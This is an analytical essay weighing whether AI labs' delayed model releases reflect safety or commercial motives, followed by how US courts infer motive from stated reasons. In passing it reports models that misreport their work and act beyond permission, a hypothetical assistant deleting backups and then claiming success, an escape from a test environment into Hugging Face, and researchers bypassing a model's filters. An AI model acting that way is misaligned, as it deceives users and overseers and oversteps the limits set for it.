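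The post of 2 June is another clue. Anthropic can't have built and tested the missing safeguards in a week. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government testers, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic probably had better safeguards in mind when it wrote the post, which described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. Fable's filters were strong but imprecise and stopped a good deal of legitimate security work, so Anthropic launched with a cruder solution than the one it had just said it needed.

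Penn told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could" and would reduce the false alarms later. That is a reasonable approach to a launch. But if crude filters were good enough in June, the company might have been able to build them by May, and a lack of chips would explain why it didn't hurry.

Computing capacity still affected who could use Fable after the launch. When the model returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend only half of their weekly limits on it and planned to charge separately for it after a week. Anthropic instead kept Fable in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the original plan to compute concerns and argued that competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had made it untenable. If he is right, the company could find more chips for Fable when it might otherwise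 lose customers to a rival. It had less to lose by waiting in April, when Mythos Preview beat competing models in Anthropic's own tests.

The most likely explanation is that danger determined who got Mythos Preview and what they could do with it, while compute affected how long everyone else had to wait. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, but the second rests on a leaked draft, a price cut and some suggestive dates. If the chips had arrived in May and the safeguards in September, outsiders could have tested the two explanations by seeing whether Anthropic widened access in between.

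### The sceptics and the flaws that Mythos found

Thompson called Anthropic's approach to announcing Mythos "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, though he added that the wolf does eventually come in the story. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* drew a parallel with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and found "elements of a publicity stunt", but allowed that the caution might be justified. The article also noted that 99% of the flaws Mythos had reportedly found were still unfixed and that Anthropic had not said how many it had confirmed, so in April outsiders had to take much of the claim on trust.

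Even then, some of the evidence did not depend on Anthropic's word. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that an attacker could use to crash machines over a network. It had also found a chain of bugs that gave it full control of a Linux system. Developers had already released patches for both, which suggests the flaws were real. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by the company's count. Thompson tried Fable that month and accepted in Stratechery that the model probably was better at finding and exploiting security problems, and that the cautious rollout was justified.

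This evidence shows that Anthropic didn't make the danger up, but it doesn't settle why the company withheld the model. Mythos could break into software in April and its successor could still do so in June, so the danger alone can't explain why Anthropic refused a general release in April but went ahead with one in June. Anthropic's safeguards, chips and prices had all changed in between. Even in April, Thompson supported using Mythos to fix software and saw no conflict in also thinking that Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep it from the public.

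### What the government's order adds

The government order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after their launch. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, though every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

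The company then trained another filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

The weeks when Fable was off the market are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the government imposed the withdrawal. Anthropic's objection is more informative. The company argued that one narrow way around the filters did not justify recalling a product, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new models in the industry. It was evidently willing to accept some risk of misuse to sell Fable widely, and it had warned at launch that nobody could make the filters perfect. Its caution in April could still be sincere, because the public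 would have got Mythos Preview without these filters. But Anthropic's standard was never zero risk, so its leaders had to decide how much risk was too much, and other motives can influence that decision.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. Besides delaying the release, the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promised to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios reported that the new controls included isolated test environments and monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent.

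OpenAI soon added a second reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company announced that it was pausing some model work, and Sam Altman told a journalist that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes worked against the goals people had given them. OpenAI also disclosed that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy it said required the slowdown, so outsiders can't assume that it will treat the next model with similar abilities the same way.

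OpenAI gave no length for the pause in either announcement. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and by 28 September it was preparing to launch a successor within weeks. The slowdown probably delayed the public release by less than two months. The delay may have been much shorter, since OpenAI had not published a launch date.

The compute explanation fits Astra worse than it fits Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI had boasted to investors that it was adding capacity faster than Anthropic, and a shortage of chips for serving customers would give a company no reason to tighten security in its own laboratories. The publicity explanation is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI gave the story to a news outlet first. But it was an awkward time to advertise dangerous models, because in July other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform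 where developers share AI models. A source told Axios that this incident changed how the laboratories think about safety. It would also have made OpenAI's lawyers and press office more cautious.

OpenAI also had to think about keeping its staff. Its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and other safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that without a pause even more researchers would leave. Keeping valuable employees is a business motive, but in this case it exists only because the employees care about safety. It would have given even an executive who didn't share their fears a reason to pause.

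OpenAI appeared to be giving up more than Anthropic had in April. Fable 5 was on sale, and Anthropic had just declared that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so it was a bad time for OpenAI to risk falling behind. Neither company seems to have published an estimate of what its delay cost.

Outsiders also can't easily verify the internal pause, which may have been the most expensive part. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government about its plans to delay the release. Earlier in the week of the first announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Their statements make it likely that OpenAI slowed something down, but they don't show how much.

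### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of bad products

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch and that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. According to the article, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

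The two accounts give the same reason but differ in tone. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, while the Journal reported that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. The accounts are not independent, because Zeff's details about the failures come from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The Journal's story is still more useful for studying motive because it describes what the model did wrong.

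These faults would also have put off customers. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a database doesn't want it to delete the backups without permission and then report that all went well. A software company with no interest in AI safety might therefore have cancelled such a model to protect its reputation, and fear of lawsuits would have led to the same decision. The model's other improvements count slightly against the idea that it was simply a poor product, since OpenAI gave up something customers would have paid for.

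OpenAI probably didn't lose much by cancelling the improved version of GPT-6 Astra. The existing version was still on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that the improved one might have earned. It also planned to work on safer models instead, which it expected to be even more capable, and the sooner it released one, the less revenue it would lose. By contrast, Anthropic kept an entire new class of model from most of its customers when it withheld Mythos Preview, but it may not have had enough chips to serve them.

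OpenAI's motive would have been easier to infer if the model had had a different fault. Suppose GPT-6.1 had been honest and obedient but unusually good at helping criminals write convincing fraudulent emails. Most customers would never have noticed, and the victims would have been people with no connection to OpenAI. If OpenAI had cancelled that model, concern for product quality or customer loyalty would not have explained the decision, though fear of lawsuits still might have.

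### When safety costs money

A company's conduct can rule out explanations more easily than it can prove one. After Anthropic sold Fable to everyone but kept Mythos 5 back, a chip shortage could no longer be the only explanation for keeping Mythos from the public. No similar fact shows whether OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety or product quality, and studying the cancellation more closely won't reveal one, because either motive would have led to the same decision.

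The most telling case would be one in which safety and profit conflict. The model would be finished and popular with testers, the company would have the chips to serve it, and a rival would already be selling something similar. The danger would fall on outsiders rather than customers. If the company still waited for months, it would be hard to explain the delay by anything other than concern about the danger. A launch would show that any concern its leaders had was not enough to stop them.

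OpenAI's slowdown in August comes closest to showing a safety motive, because the company had capacity and its main rival kept selling. But the slowdown was short, much of it happened out of public view, and the Hugging Face break-in and the departure of researchers gave OpenAI other reasons to be careful. Anthropic's continued restriction of Mythos has lasted longer, but it probably loses Anthropic little business, since most customers can do what they want with Fable.

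Competition may produce a clearer case. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Once a rival sells such a model to anyone who asks, each month that Mythos stays restricted will cost Anthropic more. To judge the decision to keep it restricted, outsiders will also need to know how many chips Anthropic has to spare.

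## How courts infer motive from a stated reason

A judge can order an AI company to disclose how many chips it has to spare, which outsiders can only guess. US courts also have long experience deciding whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one. They mostly do this in cases about employers and government agencies, since a company may normally withhold a product for any reason. An employer may not fire a worker because of race or age, and officials may not punish people for criticising the government, so the outcome of those cases depends on motive.

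Suppose Vera Lind's firm had promised a customer, Marlow, access to the new model in June. Marlow paid extra for guaranteed capacity, so the contract allows the firm to delay for any reason except a shortage of chips. When the model doesn't arrive, Marlow sues, and Lind answers that the firm held it back because of the danger. A court might not apply the rules from employment and constitutional cases to a contract dispute, but those rules show which facts would help each side.

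### When the stated reason is false

A Missouri halfway house fired Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, in 1984 and said he had broken its rules. The trial judge didn't believe this explanation, but thought Hicks's boss might have disliked him personally and was not convinced that the motive was race. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Hicks did not automatically win just because the judge had rejected the employer's explanation.

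Roger Reeves's employer said it fired him for errors in attendance records, but he said the real reason was his age. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2000) held that jurors may infer from a false explanation that an employer is hiding discrimination. It reasoned in part that the employer is in the best position to give the actual reason. But a false explanation is not always enough, for example when the evidence clearly points to a different, lawful motive.

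Suppose Marlow proves that Lind's engineers had finished the safeguards by June. The judge could then infer that the firm was short of chips, because Lind knows why she delayed and has given a reason that the evidence contradicts. But the judge could also infer that the model kept crashing and Lind was too embarrassed to admit it.

Courts also look at whether an explanation has changed. If Lind cites the hospital attack in May, unreliable software in July and a threatened lawsuit at trial, the judge may suspect that she is trying out excuses, though all three reasons could still be true. The change is most suspicious if she gives each new reason only after Marlow has disproved the last one.

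### When there was more than one reason

The Mt. Healthy school district in Ohio decided not to renew the contract of a teacher named Doyle. He had argued with cafeteria staff, sworn at students and made obscene gestures to girls, according to FIRE's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*. He had also told a radio station about the principal's memo on how teachers should dress, and this was the only one of these acts that the Constitution protected.

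In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set out a test for cases in which a teacher claims he lost his job because of protected speech. The teacher must first show that the speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The school board can still win by proving that it would probably have made the same decision even if he had not spoken. If the board did not have this defense, a teacher who was about to lose his job for good reasons could keep it by speaking publicly, for example by calling a radio station.

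This tests whether a reason was decisive, and the party that made the decision has to prove what it would have done without that reason. If Marlow shows that the chip shortage influenced the board's vote, Lind's firm has to prove that the danger alone would have caused the same delay. The engineers expected to finish the safeguards in August, so the firm could probably justify the delay until then, but not the rest of the delay until October. If the safeguards had needed until December, the firm would probably win for the whole period, even though the shortage was one of its motives. A verdict for the firm would therefore not rule out the shortage as a motive.

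### When the decision came before the reason

In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But Ross had started working to add the question a week after taking office, without any concern for that law, according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). His staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on voting rights as the reason.

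The Supreme Court voted five to four to send the decision back to Ross's department. Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) explains that the Court found his reason "reasonable and reasonably explained" but contrived. The majority did not have to establish his real reason, because the evidence already showed that the stated one did not explain his decision. An undisclosed motive alone would not have been enough, because the majority accepted that officials may have reasons they don't state.

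If Marlow found an April message from Lind telling her staff to plan for an October launch, the May test result could not have been Lind's original reason for waiting. The case against Lind would be stronger if she had then asked one engineer after another for a test that would justify the delay. The message alone is weaker evidence, because she might later have found a danger that would have stopped an earlier launch anyway.

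A departure from normal procedure can also help Marlow. Suppose the firm's safety committee normally reviews alarming test results before the board votes, but this time the committee learned of the result from the public announcement. The judge might infer that the board didn't much care about the result, although a board frightened by the result might also have skipped the review.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

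In 2026, two federal courts examined the security reason the US government gave for shutting out the AI company Anthropic. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was really punishing it for its public criticism.

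The order of events became important evidence.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatens to designate Anthropic a risk unless it accepts "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raises the option of declaring it essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
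| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael writes a four-page memo explaining the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal |

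In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. She found that Anthropic's speech had been a substantial motive for the government's actions. Hegseth had complained about the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its hostility in the press as a reason to distrust it. The government therefore had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin stressed that showing it could have done so was not enough.

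She decided that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The only analysis of the risk was Michael's memo, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government also relied on a message in which Amodei had criticised the department to his staff. The article revealing that message came out on 4 March, according to the government's own index. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, and nothing suggested that officials knew of the message then.

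Lin also found officials' conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. They had considered declaring Anthropic essential, kept negotiating with it after calling it a threat, and later discussed working with it on Mythos. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to the model once the military had installed it, and the government stopped defending his claim. The ban also covered agencies with no role in national security. When Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, she had pointed out that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

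This is strong evidence that fear of sabotage doesn't explain everything the government did. It is weaker evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism rather than the refusal itself. Hegseth's ultimatum came two days before Amodei's statement and demanded a change to the contract, not silence. He then acted at about the deadline he had set. He might have punished a quiet refusal just as harshly to warn other suppliers. Lin answered that Hegseth made the threat only after the dispute had reached the press, and that officials repeatedly cited Anthropic's public statements when they explained the punishment.

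The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reviewed a designation Hegseth had made under a different law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. On 25 September, they ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

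The two courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same fear, perhaps partly because one trusted the government's judgment more than the other. In April the D.C. Circuit had been reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin agreed that judges should defer to the government on national security, but she thought it had offered too little evidence to justify deference.

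On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, as Huamani reported. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

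Officials had also accused Anthropic of hidden motives. Hegseth claimed that it wanted a veto over military operations, and Michael claimed that it was using the negotiations for publicity. The case depended on the government's motives, so Lin did not have to decide whether safety was Anthropic's real reason for the restrictions, and her ruling does not establish that it was.

### Laws against false safety statements

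SB 53, a 2025 California law, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management but exempts statements made in good faith. It also forbids large developers to misstate whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

If Lind invented the hospital test, she may have broken this law, provided the danger she described was large enough to count as catastrophic. The law covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so it could also apply to a company that overstates a danger for publicity. But if the test was real and she lied only about why she delayed the launch, the law is harder to apply, because it doesn't mention motives. The attorney general could argue that she misled people about how her firm manages risk by implying that it holds back dangerous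 models until safeguards are ready. The ban took effect in January 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on its scope.

A company that says its safety framework required a delay takes a greater legal risk, because others can compare the claim with the framework. OpenAI made such a claim about Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, said that its policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in the safety documents it required. That ban did not cover a company's motives for choosing a release date. Lawmakers have since amended the act, and no court has applied it because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

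Investors may have a better claim over a false motive. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court held that directors can mislead shareholders by giving reasons they don't believe when asking for their votes. But besides proving a hidden motive, the shareholders had to show that the statement was misleading about its subject, which in that case was whether the merger price was fair. If Lind's firm asked shareholders to approve a deal and blamed its delay on a danger, the shareholders might lose if the danger was real, even if it wasn't the firm's motive.

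These laws penalize companies for lying about a danger, so readers have some reason to trust what a company says about its model. They have less reason to trust its claim that the danger decided the release date. Companies can also avoid the penalty by saying less or speaking more vaguely.

### Burdens of proof and compelled evidence

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its account is more likely than not. In the invented set of 200 decisions, the probability that safety was decisive was 54% when a company cited it. A judge who accepted that figure would have to find that safety was decisive, while someone studying the company could continue to treat it as slightly more likely than not.

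If the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the case. Suppose nobody can tell whether the danger alone would have delayed Lind's model until October. Marlow loses if it has to prove that the chip shortage was decisive, but on the same evidence it wins if the firm has to prove that it would have waited anyway.

Courts can demand evidence that other people never see. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal this way, and Lin could read Michael's private emails and the agencies' internal instructions. Judges can also infer more from what is missing. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures before he designated Anthropic. Lin found no discussion of any in the government's certified record, and inferred that he had never properly considered them. An omission from a company's announcement doesn't support such an inference, because the company never had to produce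 a full record.
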